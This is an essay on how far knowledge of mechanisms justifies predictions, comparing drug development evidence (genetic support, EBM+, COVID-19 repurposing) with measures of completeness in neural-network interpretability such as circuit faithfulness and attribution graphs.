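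Parkkinen and colleagues (2018) give dalcetrapib as an example of a drug with arguably good mechanistic evidence that still failed. It raises the ratio of HDL to LDL cholesterol, which doctors expected to prevent coronary heart disease, but a large randomized trial found no significant effect on the risk. Researchers then divided patients by a genetic difference and found that the drug seemed to help one group and harm another, effects that could have cancelled out in the average. Parkkinen and colleagues considered this conclusion credible. But a later trial, dal-GenE, gave the drug only to patients with the favourable variant and did not find a statistically significant benefit. The genetic explanation may still be partly right, but it was not reliable enough to justify the original prediction.

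Knowledge of mechanisms did help in a harder case than goitre, that of the HIV drug abacavir. About 5% of patients had a severe and sometimes life-threatening allergic reaction to it, and doctors could not predict who would. Researchers noticed that several similar drug reactions seemed to involve the molecules that present foreign substances to immune cells, so they looked at the genes for those molecules. In 2002 they found that the reaction to abacavir occurred in people with a variant called HLA-B\*5701. Doctors now test patients for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much rarer.

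Nobody could have inferred this variant's role from the general mechanism. The researchers had to compare patients who had reacted with patients who had not. They used mechanistic reasoning to decide where to look, and the comparison confirmed their choice. Mechanistic reasoning can therefore succeed in difficult cases, but the best examples also involve clinical data. The purely mechanistic part is usually either very simple, as with goitre, or a hypothesis that researchers then test.

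### Does better evidence predict success?

If the criteria are sound, treatments with better mechanistic evidence should succeed more often. Drug development is a rough test of this, because nearly every drug that enters human trials has a proposed mechanism and some support from laboratory or animal experiments.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications on drugs that entered trials between 1963 and 2017. The average failure rate was 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. More recently, the data company Citeline's estimate of the chance of approval fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates did not improve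 in 2025.

Some drugs fail for commercial reasons, which aren't evidence about mechanisms. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, mainly poor efficacy or safety. For every 100 drugs that enter trials, this would mean about 70 biological failures, 21 other failures and 9 approvals. If we exclude the 21 other failures, 9 of 79 drugs succeed, or about 11%. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, but their estimate of the overall failure rate is close to others.

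Biologists have learned an enormous amount about mechanisms since the 1960s, and these figures don't show that such knowledge is unhelpful, because regulators have raised their standards and new drugs often have to compete with better existing ones. Success rates also vary greatly between diseases. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives rates from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, and lists confidence in the biology of the disease as one reason for such differences, along with trial design, competition and regulation.

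Drugs developed with AI provide a more useful comparison, because AI has so far improved some parts of drug development more than others. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, while Phase II trials test whether it works against the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, cites an analysis in which molecules discovered with AI succeeded in Phase I about 80 to 90% of the time, well above the historical average. Their success rate in Phase II was about 40%, no better than the historical average. Roland found a similar pattern at small companies, where drugs developed with AI had a 75% success rate in Phase I and no advantage in Phase II.

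In most of the programmes Roland describes, companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that was already known. They may have made better molecules without learning more about whether acting on the target would help patients. This would explain why only the Phase I results improved, and it fits the view that incomplete knowledge of disease mechanisms causes many failures. However, both samples are small, and companies that use AI may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

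The best evidence that some knowledge of mechanisms improves the odds comes from human genetics. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 13,022 pairs of a drug target and a disease that had reached at least Phase I. They counted a pair as having genetic support if variation in the target's gene was associated with the same disease or a very similar one. They then calculated

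relative success = success rate with genetic support / success rate without it.

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from a database of Mendelian diseases, which mutations in a single gene can cause. If 9% of programmes without genetic support succeed, these ratios imply success rates of about 23% and 33% for programmes with it. So genetic support makes a large difference, but most supported drugs still fail.

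Two findings suggest that the link between gene and disease matters. Relative success was higher when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene. Genetic support also made the most difference in Phases II and III, which test efficacy, and the least in Phase I. The size of the genetic effect made no clear difference, and Minikel and colleagues think this is because a variant's effect on disease is a poor guide to how strongly it alters the protein. A drug can therefore have a large effect even when the variant that pointed to its target has a small one.

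Human genetics has an advantage over most laboratory evidence because people who carry a variant have usually lived with it since conception. The variant's association with a disease therefore reflects every pathway through which the gene acts, including undiscovered ones. In this respect, genetic evidence is more like a clinical study than a description of a mechanism, so the results of Minikel and colleagues support testing the whole chain in humans more than they support adding detail to part of it. A drug's effects can still differ from the variant's, because the drug may act on other proteins and patients start taking it only after they become ill.

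The study is also only an indirect test of the criteria. Minikel and colleagues did not consider whether a disease-causing variant makes the gene more or less active, so they counted a drug as supported even if it changed the target's activity in the wrong direction. Of 38 approved pairs for which they had dates and evidence from large genetic surveys, 18 gained that evidence only in the year of approval or later. The companies therefore cannot have succeeded in those cases by acting on that evidence. This also means the study is not a record of predictions made in advance.

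A genetic association is also far from enough to identify a good drug target. For type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence. Of 217 genes that large surveys had linked to the disease before 2020, only one without Mendelian evidence was the target of an approved drug. Companies have never tried to develop drugs for many of these genes, so the others would not necessarily fail as targets.

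A direct test would require researchers to rate the mechanistic evidence for many treatments against criteria like Howick's before the trials began, and then compare the ratings with the results. That would be difficult now because published studies and reviews still tend to describe mechanisms inconsistently or with little detail, as *Mechanisms Matter* noted in November 2026.

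## What incomplete mechanistic knowledge can still support

Doctors know few mechanisms well enough to satisfy criteria like Howick's. Some philosophers accept this but still think partial knowledge is useful, because showing that a treatment will fail takes less knowledge than showing that it will work. Others want to combine evidence about mechanisms with clinical studies, so that a conclusion does not rest on either alone.

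### Confirming and disconfirming use

Perez Gonzalez and Rocca consider a doctor deciding whether a trial's result applies to her patient. Her use of mechanisms is confirming if she argues that the treatment will work because the patient's relevant mechanisms resemble the participants', and disconfirming if she argues that it will not work because they differ. Suppose a drug that reduces stomach acid relieved symptoms in a trial that excluded people with an unusually sensitive gut. If her patient has such a gut, reducing the acid may not be enough, so she should lower her expectations even if she knows little else about the patient.

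Perez Gonzalez and Rocca list four difficulties for confirming use and argue that they matter much less for disconfirming use:

| Difficulty | Confirming use | Disconfirming use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing mechanisms | No trouble-free method shows how similar two mechanisms are | One relevant difference is enough, and comparative process tracing can often find it |
| Gaps in knowledge | The mechanisms may differ in a part nobody has discovered | The known difference remains, whatever else is undiscovered |
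| Unknown interfering mechanisms | They may mask the expected effect | They would have to compensate exactly for the difference |
| Irregular behaviour | Similar mechanisms may act differently in this patient | The irregularity would also have to compensate exactly |

The first two rows follow from logic. A chain of five necessary links works only if all five hold, so a doctor needs good evidence for every link to conclude that a treatment works through it. But if a test shows with 95% confidence that one link is broken, the chance that the treatment works through that chain is at most 5%, even if the other four links hold.

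Using mechanistic knowledge for confirmation is safer for some treatments than for others. Inhaled anaesthetics interfere with ion channels that nerve cells use to pass on signals, and these channels work similarly in most animals. Perez Gonzalez and Rocca therefore think a doctor can be fairly confident that an anaesthetic will work on an obese patient with diabetes, even if the trials included nobody like her. The doctor should be less confident about a drug aimed at the abnormal growth of one type of cancer. Even with the anaesthetic, the doctor cannot easily predict how long it will act, because fat absorbs the gas and releases it slowly. The doctor's confidence may also come as much from long experience with anaesthetics in all sorts of patients as from knowledge of ion channels.

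Their example of disconfirming use is botulinum toxin, which paralyses muscles by stopping nerve cells from releasing chemical messengers. Doctors use it to treat many conditions, but the response varies with age and the type and stage of the illness, which makes it hard to predict who will benefit. During long-term treatment, some patients develop antibodies that neutralize the toxin. A doctor who finds these antibodies can expect a weaker effect, or none, even without understanding everything else that influences the response.

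### Does compensation have to be exact?

The last two rows of the table depend on a premise that is easier to doubt. Perez Gonzalez and Rocca argue that an unknown mechanism could make the treatment work only if it "exactly compensated" for the known difference, which they consider highly unlikely in something as complex as the body. But the compensation must be exact only for the patient to benefit as much as the trial's participants did, and a smaller benefit may still be worth having.

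Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points in a trial, and that a known difference in the patient removes 10 of them. If unknown mechanisms restore *c* points, then

fall in the patient's blood pressure = 12 − 10 + *c*.

The patient does as well as the participants only if *c* is exactly 10. But if the doctor considers a fall of 5 points worthwhile, any *c* of 3 or more is enough. If the difference had removed only 6 points, the drug would have been worth taking without any compensation.

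The body pushes many quantities back toward their usual levels when something disturbs them, so close compensation is not always a coincidence. This is why compactin hardly changed cholesterol in rats, and similar regulation could also offset a difference between two patients.

Disconfirming use is therefore most reliable when the difference breaks a step that every route to the outcome passes through, but a doctor with incomplete knowledge may not know whether there is another route. Predicting a reduced benefit is also safer than predicting none. In the example, the patient gets less benefit than the participants did for any *c* below 10. Perez Gonzalez and Rocca claim in general that a relevant difference means the treatment will not produce its intended effect, but for botulinum toxin they conclude only that the effect will be reduced or neutralized.

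### Showing harm and showing safety

Perez Gonzalez and Rocca conclude that it is easier to show from mechanisms that a treatment is unsafe than that it is safe. A claim of safety covers every harm the treatment might do, including harms nobody has thought of, whereas a claim that it works concerns one known effect. If a patient is allergic to an ingredient of a drug, her doctor can predict a bad reaction without checking for anything else. But to predict that the drug is safe for her, the doctor would have to rule out every harmful mechanism.

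Doctors cannot always test for the mechanisms that make a treatment harmful. Some, such as the psychological mechanisms that lead to addiction, cannot be tested for directly. Tests for others cost too much. One dengue vaccine can lead to a deadly infection in people who have never had dengue, and many countries where the disease is common cannot afford to give every child a blood test first. Some harmful mechanisms are unknown. Researchers discovered only in 1989, by chance, that grapefruit juice interferes with many drugs. Such interactions can be dangerous. For example, many foods and drugs change how the body absorbs the blood thinner warfarin, and an excess can cause fatal bleeding.

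Finally, the patient may have a harmful mechanism that was absent from the people studied. The epilepsy drug valproic acid causes a rare, fatal liver reaction in some children. Doctors began using it in the 1970s, but for decades they could not predict which children were at risk. Researchers eventually linked the reaction to mutations affecting the protein POLG.

The HIV drug abacavir can cause a severe allergic reaction linked to the HLA-B\*5701 variant. A patient who tests negative for the variant is very unlikely to have this reaction, but the drug may still harm her in other ways. A patient who tests positive might not react, but her doctor will avoid the drug because the reaction can kill and other treatments exist. Perez Gonzalez and Rocca acknowledge that this decision partly reflects values. Doctors have to rely more on mechanisms when judging harm, because researchers cannot ethically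 design trials to cause it and most trials are too short to detect delayed effects.

Doctors who tried mycophenolic acid against MERS could have anticipated the danger from its known mechanism. The drug suppresses the immune system by depriving T cells, which help fight infections, of a building block for DNA and RNA. Aronson and colleagues argue that this should have ruled out clinical testing. In a later marmoset study, more treated animals died than untreated ones.

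But knowing that mycophenolic acid suppresses the immune system was not enough to show that it would harm patients with MERS. Aronson and colleagues note that the immune system may contribute to the lung damage in MERS, so suppressing it could help some patients. Dexamethasone, a steroid that also suppresses the immune system, later reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen. The known mechanism was still a good reason to test mycophenolic acid in marmosets before giving it to patients, and that test would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

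Mistaken warnings can also do harm, as when doctors withheld beta-blockers from patients with heart failure. A harmful mechanism can show that a treatment carries a risk without showing that the risk outweighs the benefit.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson give mechanisms a larger role. According to their thesis, which Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, restates and defends, establishing that *A* causes *B* in medicine normally requires establishing two things:

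1. *A* and *B* are appropriately correlated.
2. Some mechanism links *A* to *B* and can account for the correlation.

The correlation is appropriate if the probability of *B* still depends on *A* when researchers hold fixed the other factors, *C*, that might explain the link. In symbols, P(*B* | *A*, *C*) differs from P(*B* | not-*A*, *C*). The second requirement is only that a mechanism exists, so researchers do not need to know its details. To "establish" a claim, researchers must be confident enough to use it as evidence for other claims, and must not expect later findings to overturn it. A doctor can reasonably act on a claim that falls short of this standard, especially if the treatment is cheap and harmless. "Normally" allows for exceptions, such as causes that consist of something not happening.

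Williamson's main argument is that correlations can have many explanations besides causation, including chance, bias and two things that both happen to increase over time. His example is mobile phones. A large study found more cases of certain cancers among the people who spent the most time on calls, and a Swedish study had similar results. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and did not treat the causal claim as established.

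Howick replies that doctors have accepted many treatments without knowing how they work. Besides aspirin, he mentions general anaesthesia, which they still do not fully understand, and electrical stimulation of the brain, which reduces the tremors of Parkinson's disease for unknown reasons. He also thinks demanding a mechanism is dangerous. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures prevented a deadly fever in new mothers, but other doctors rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson cite this history to support their thesis, but Howick points out that many mothers and babies would have survived if doctors had accepted the clinical results.

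Williamson doubts that doctors accepted aspirin and anaesthesia because of comparative studies alone, since both treatments are older than such studies. His main answer, which he gave Howick in their exchange, is that a clinical study can itself be evidence of a mechanism. If enough good studies find a large effect, and researchers can rule out bias, chance and the other alternatives, only causation can explain the correlation, so some mechanism must be responsible. The thesis therefore requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, but the same studies may provide both. Williamson adds that clinical studies rarely meet all these conditions on their own.

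This answer deals with the counterexamples, but it makes the thesis less demanding than it first appears. Once excellent trials have ruled out every other explanation, a doctor has nothing more to check to meet the second requirement. The philosopher Donald Gillies prefers to weaken the thesis openly, so that a plausible mechanism is enough. He thinks researchers had established that smoking causes lung cancer when the mechanism was still only plausible.

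The thesis matters more in practice when trials are missing or hard to believe. Some newborns' lungs are too immature to put enough oxygen into the blood. Observational studies suggested that oxygenating the blood with a machine outside the body raised their survival from about 20% to 80%, and doctors understood very well how the machine worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, in which babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary, because the mechanism and the very large effect had already established that the treatment worked.

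In other cases, the absence of a mechanism may outweigh a trial's result. In 2000, a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 and had somebody pray for one group. That group's fevers and hospital stays had been shorter, though they had ended years before the prayer. Williamson argues that we should reject this result because nothing we know of could produce it. Howick thinks the trial itself is flawed because it found no reduction in deaths, the other effects were tiny, and the researcher may have picked them from many possible outcomes. These are real flaws, but most people would disbelieve the result before noticing them.

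### Reinforced reasoning

Auker‐Howlett and Wilde use the term "reinforced reasoning" for inferring that a treatment works from combined evidence of a correlation and a mechanism. The name comes from reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension. A trial measures the net effect of every mechanism involved, including undiscovered ones, so its result includes any masking effects that a prediction from mechanisms could miss. Evidence of a mechanism makes it less likely that the correlation is spurious. They use this to answer Solomon's argument that hidden mechanisms make predictions unreliable.

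Their main example is a treatment for chronic hepatitis C, a viral liver infection. Doctors used to treat it with interferon and ribavirin, the combination that researchers later tested against MERS. The body removes interferon quickly, so even patients who took three doses a week had two days without a useful amount in their blood, during which the virus could multiply. Manufacturers therefore attached a polymer, polyethylene glycol, to the interferon. The resulting "pegylated" molecule is larger, so the kidneys and cells clear it more slowly and enzymes break it down less easily. Useful amounts remain in the blood for up to a week.

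This mechanism alone did not show that pegylated interferon would work better. The added polymer also weakens interferon's binding to its receptor, and nobody could reliably predict whether the longer action would outweigh that.

The trials alone were not conclusive either. A review of 27 randomized trials found that pegylated interferon cleared the virus from the blood of more patients than the older form did. But the reviewers considered every trial to be at high risk of bias, and the only blinded trial found no advantage. They rated the evidence as moderate. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde argue that the two bodies of evidence together justified doctors in switching to the new treatment. The trials indicated that the longer action outweighed the weaker binding, and the mechanism made it less plausible that bias explained the whole difference. Drugs that act directly on the virus have since replaced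 both forms of interferon.

Some invented numbers show how much a mechanism can add. Suppose that such trial results are 90% likely if the new treatment is better and 40% likely if it is not, because of bias. Someone who initially gives the treatment a 30% chance of being better should raise this to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 49%.

If the mechanism had already raised the initial chance to 60%, the same trials would raise it to 77%. The mechanism affects the final probability even though it is not evidence about how the researchers ran the trials.

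However, the trials measured whether the virus disappeared from the blood, which is a surrogate outcome. The mechanism also explains only the effect on the virus, so the trials and the mechanism together do not show that patients live longer.

Hormone replacement therapy is a more serious problem for reinforced reasoning, because doctors had both a correlation and a plausible mechanism. A defender can reply that the evidence for the hormones' effect on the heart was weak at the last step, and that the correlation was much smaller than the one for newborns with failing lungs. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that the quality of each kind of evidence matters more than having both kinds.

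Proponents of reinforced reasoning have developed a grading procedure, EBM+, to take quality into account. As Wilde describes it, reviewers grade the correlation and the existence of a mechanism separately, on a scale from "established" to "ruled out". The causal claim gets the lower of the two grades, so if the correlation is established but the mechanism is only "arguably true", the causal claim is also only "arguably true".

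Knowing a small part of a mechanism can be enough if it is the right part. *Mechanisms in clinical practice* (Tonelli and Williamson, 2020) gives the example of ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, which Solomon uses to show how complexity makes predictions fail. Mutations in one gene impair a channel that carries chloride through the surface of cells. In under 5% of patients, the channel reaches the surface but works poorly, and researchers designed ivacaftor to activate it. In trials, the drug improved these patients' lungs, although nobody fully understood how the faulty channel damages lungs. In 2017, the FDA extended the approval to other mutations that leave a partly working channel, without requiring a randomized trial for each. The original trials had shown that activating the channel helps patients, so the main remaining question was whether the drug would also activate the other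 variants.

Tonelli and Williamson contrast ivacaftor with activated protein C, a drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A rigorous trial found that activated protein C worked, but its proposed mechanism was speculative, and many doctors were slow to adopt the drug. Later trials found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The doctors were right to be cautious, but the same caution about aspirin would have been a mistake.

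### The failure of COVID-19 drug repurposing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested hundreds of existing drugs against the disease. Maziarz and Stencel (2022), in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, argue that so many trials were bound to produce false successes. In December 2020, a public registry listed 2,302 randomized trials related to the disease, 168 of them on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, one in twenty trials of a useless drug will show a difference by chance. If none of the drugs in 2,000 trials worked, about 100 trials would still show a difference. The number of false successes would probably be lower, because in the usual two-sided test about half of these chance results would make the drug look harmful.

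Even so, most of the encouraging results could have been false. If 3% of the tested treatments work, and a trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time, the share of positive results that are false is

(0.05 × 0.97) / (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 67%.

If researchers could use mechanisms to choose better candidates, so that 30% of them worked, the share would fall to about 13%.

Hydroxychloroquine had both mechanistic and clinical support as a treatment for COVID-19. In the laboratory, it stopped the virus from infecting kidney cells from African green monkeys. In a trial of 62 patients in Wuhan, pneumonia improved in 80.6% of those who took it and 54.8% of those who did not. An observational study of 2,541 patients linked it to a 66% lower death rate. Someone who combined this evidence without checking its quality could easily have concluded that the drug worked, but larger randomized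 trials found that it did not.

Another laboratory study showed why the first result was misleading. In the monkey kidney cells, the virus depends on an enzyme that needs acid, and hydroxychloroquine reduces the acidity. In human lung cells, the virus uses a different enzyme that does not need acid, so the drug cannot stop it from entering. Maziarz and Stencel conclude that negative evidence about mechanisms is more trustworthy than positive evidence, because a drug that fails in the right cells is unlikely to work in the body, while one that works in cells may still fail in patients.

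They also think that the FDA could have avoided authorizing hydroxychloroquine if it had assessed the mechanistic evidence properly. But the lung-cell study appeared in July 2020, after the agency had authorized emergency use in March and withdrawn it in June. Regulators could have noticed in March that the evidence came only from kidney cells, which was a reason for doubt but did not show that the drug would fail. The lung-cell study also tested only one way in which the drug might help. Doctors use hydroxychloroquine against lupus and rheumatoid arthritis because it calms the immune system. It might therefore have helped COVID-19 patients without stopping the virus, and it took trials in patients to rule that out.

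### Could companies manufacture mechanisms?

Williamson (2021) argues in *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* that EBM+ is harder to manipulate than a system based on trials alone, partly because mechanistic studies often come from research teams with no stake in selling the drug. He is responding to the worry that reviewers could bend the procedure to reach the conclusion they want.

Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024), in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, reply that this would change as soon as regulators gave such studies more weight. Companies have had little financial reason to produce them so far. Mechanistic studies cost much less than trials, and a company could try many cell types, animal species and computer models until something looked like a mechanism. Researchers can commit in advance to one way of analysing a trial, but this is much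 harder for a varied programme of laboratory work. Companies could also exploit incomplete knowledge by arguing that nobody has established how their drug causes a suspected harm.

Landes and Auker-Howlett also question whether independent evidence always supports a conclusion more strongly, citing work on cases where evidence that is less independent confirms it more. Auker-Howlett and Wilde had earlier defended reinforced reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because a sound form of inference can still work badly when the people supplying the evidence want a particular answer.

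Landes and Auker-Howlett do not defend the present system, but they expect EBM+ to do at least as badly. Under the present system, the European regulator approved the flu drug Tamiflu on the basis of ten trials, although its manufacturer had run at least 107. A later review of all the trials concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the harms. No regulator has used EBM+ to approve drugs, so its error rate cannot be compared with the present system's.

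## How complete current accounts of neural network mechanisms are

Researchers who study neural networks can read every weight, record every activation, and rerun the same input as often as they like with exactly the same result. No doctor can do the equivalent with a patient. But researchers don't understand what the billions of numbers in a network do together. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it.

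With this access, researchers can switch off everything that an account of a mechanism leaves out and see whether the behaviour remains. A doctor cannot shut down every pathway in a patient except those in her explanation. Howick's "not incomplete" is a judgement about how well people have searched for gaps, whereas network researchers calculate how much of a behaviour their account reproduces, or how much remains when they remove the parts it names. From these results, researchers can tell that something is missing even when they don't know what it is. But the results apply only to the inputs they tested, and researchers may reproduce a behaviour with a set of components without understanding what those components do.

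### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined the measures that later work builds on. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced this to a circuit of 26 heads, which work roughly as follows:

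1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. A third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The measure of the behaviour was the model's raw score (its logit) for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The full model's average was 3.56.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit can do the task alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The circuit scored 0.46 lower than the full model, keeping 87% of its performance.

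A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they remove the same set of components *K* from both the circuit and the model:

incompleteness = | score of circuit without *K* − score of model without *K* |.

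This should be small for every choice of *K*. In the example with two circuits, removing the entire known circuit leaves nothing in the account, but the model still works.

Nobody can check every *K*, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and then whole groups of heads with the same role, and the circuit looked complete both times. They then searched specifically for bad cases and found incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. If they had stopped after the first two tests, they might reasonably have called the account "not incomplete" in Howick's sense.

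The researchers also left the model's MLP layers, which process information within one position of the text, out of their investigation. They scored the circuit with these layers working normally, and when they disabled all but the first, the model could no longer do the task.

The account still supported a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should lead it to choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the share of cases in which the model chose the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. However, predicting that a model will fail takes less knowledge than predicting that it will succeed. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the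 model processes them.

Researchers now usually express both measures as ratios. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the common version, where *m* is the average score and "nothing" means the model with every component overwritten:

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

completeness = [*m*(model without circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

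Faithfulness measures how much of a model's performance a circuit reproduces on its own, and completeness measures how much remains when the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.6, the model without the circuit 1, and the model with everything removed 0. Faithfulness is then 0.9, but a quarter of the performance remains without the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) recommends reporting the effect of removal because faithfulness measures what a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it.

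The numbers also depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues retested the 26 heads in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 when they overwrote the other heads with average values and 0.64 when they used values from a different sentence. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, such choices can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

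### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An attention head is a large part that may do many jobs, so researchers at Anthropic turned to features as smaller building blocks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build a more readable stand-in for a language model and use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to the next word. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. It works like this:

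1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, each of which reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the substitute to match the original outputs while keeping only a few features active at a time.
2. Put the substitute in place of the MLP layers. The result is the replacement model.
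3. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it. Copy its attention patterns, which determine where each position draws information from, and hold them fixed. Then add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the original MLP output minus the substitute's output. This gives a local replacement model for that one prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions simply add up.
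5. Remove the less important features and connections, and group related features by hand. With the default settings this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Suppress or boost features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. They contain whatever the substitute failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The graph shows no inputs to an error term, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can't trace it any further. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar construction, lists both the errors and the words of the prompt as starting points of the graph.

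The errors are large. With 30 million features, the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% (zero would be a perfect copy). The best replacement for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. Without error terms or fixed attention, the 18-layer replacement model picked the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they excluded those on which the original was more than 80% confident.

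Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors take up. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. It defines the replacement score as the share of paths from prompt to output that pass only through features. Both scores should be high, unlike the completeness score of a circuit.

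One example graph from Ameisen and colleagues has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because it measures whole paths, and the gaps at each step compound, just as a long chain of plausible medical steps is less certain than any one of them. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for about 64% of two-step paths and 51% of three-step paths.

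Some of the graphs have led to convincing discoveries. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain unless the model had used the intermediate step.

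But they chose their examples because the method had worked on them. They roughly estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They therefore caution that finding no sign of danger in a model with this method would be only slight evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

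### Improvements in 2026

Graphs for small models now score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these substitutes, reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. Both models are far smaller than today's leading systems. The substitutes also left 20 to 30% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, so a graph can score well without accounting for much of the underlying activity. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* also suggests that graph scores and reconstruction accuracy can diverge. Of the three versions it compared, the one with the highest completeness and replacement scores had slightly worse reconstruction than the standard version.

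Researchers have also made progress on attention, which attribution graphs take as given. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three open models with three to four billion weights learn made-up labels from a prompt. The prompt might list a dozen sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the complaints, and end with an unlabelled sentence. In their account, about twenty attention heads copy the type of each sentence to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety other heads find labels whose stored type matches the new sentence and copy them to the output. An earlier signal switches this lookup on once any label has appeared twice.

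Gao and Gao tested the first step by swapping sentences. When they replaced one example with a sentence of the opposite type, the odds between the two labels shifted by a factor of about 18 on average. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same type hardly changed the odds. The heads in their account can also reproduce the behaviour without the other heads.

This is one of the fullest accounts of a behaviour in models of this size, but it covers only a narrow behaviour, choosing between two labels after at most twelve examples. Much of the account also describes large groups of heads rather than individual ones. Removing six of the heads that the researchers had identified as copying sentence types did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

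### Whether circuits are stable

Researchers usually find the circuit for a task by averaging over many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean. If a connection's effects varied that much and followed a bell curve, they would differ from the average by more than 50% on about a third of prompts. Exact measurements are too slow for larger models, and the fast approximations researchers use instead varied even more, with standard deviations often above the mean.

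Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random resamples of the same data and used each to search for a circuit. They measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Overlap was higher, at about 0.80, when they paraphrased the prompts. But in one case, changing two search settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09.

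Researchers may understand a component correctly even if its effect varies between prompts. A drug's effect also varies between patients, and a doctor can accept this if she knows which patients will respond. But a circuit averaged over prompts does not show on which prompts a component will have its effect.

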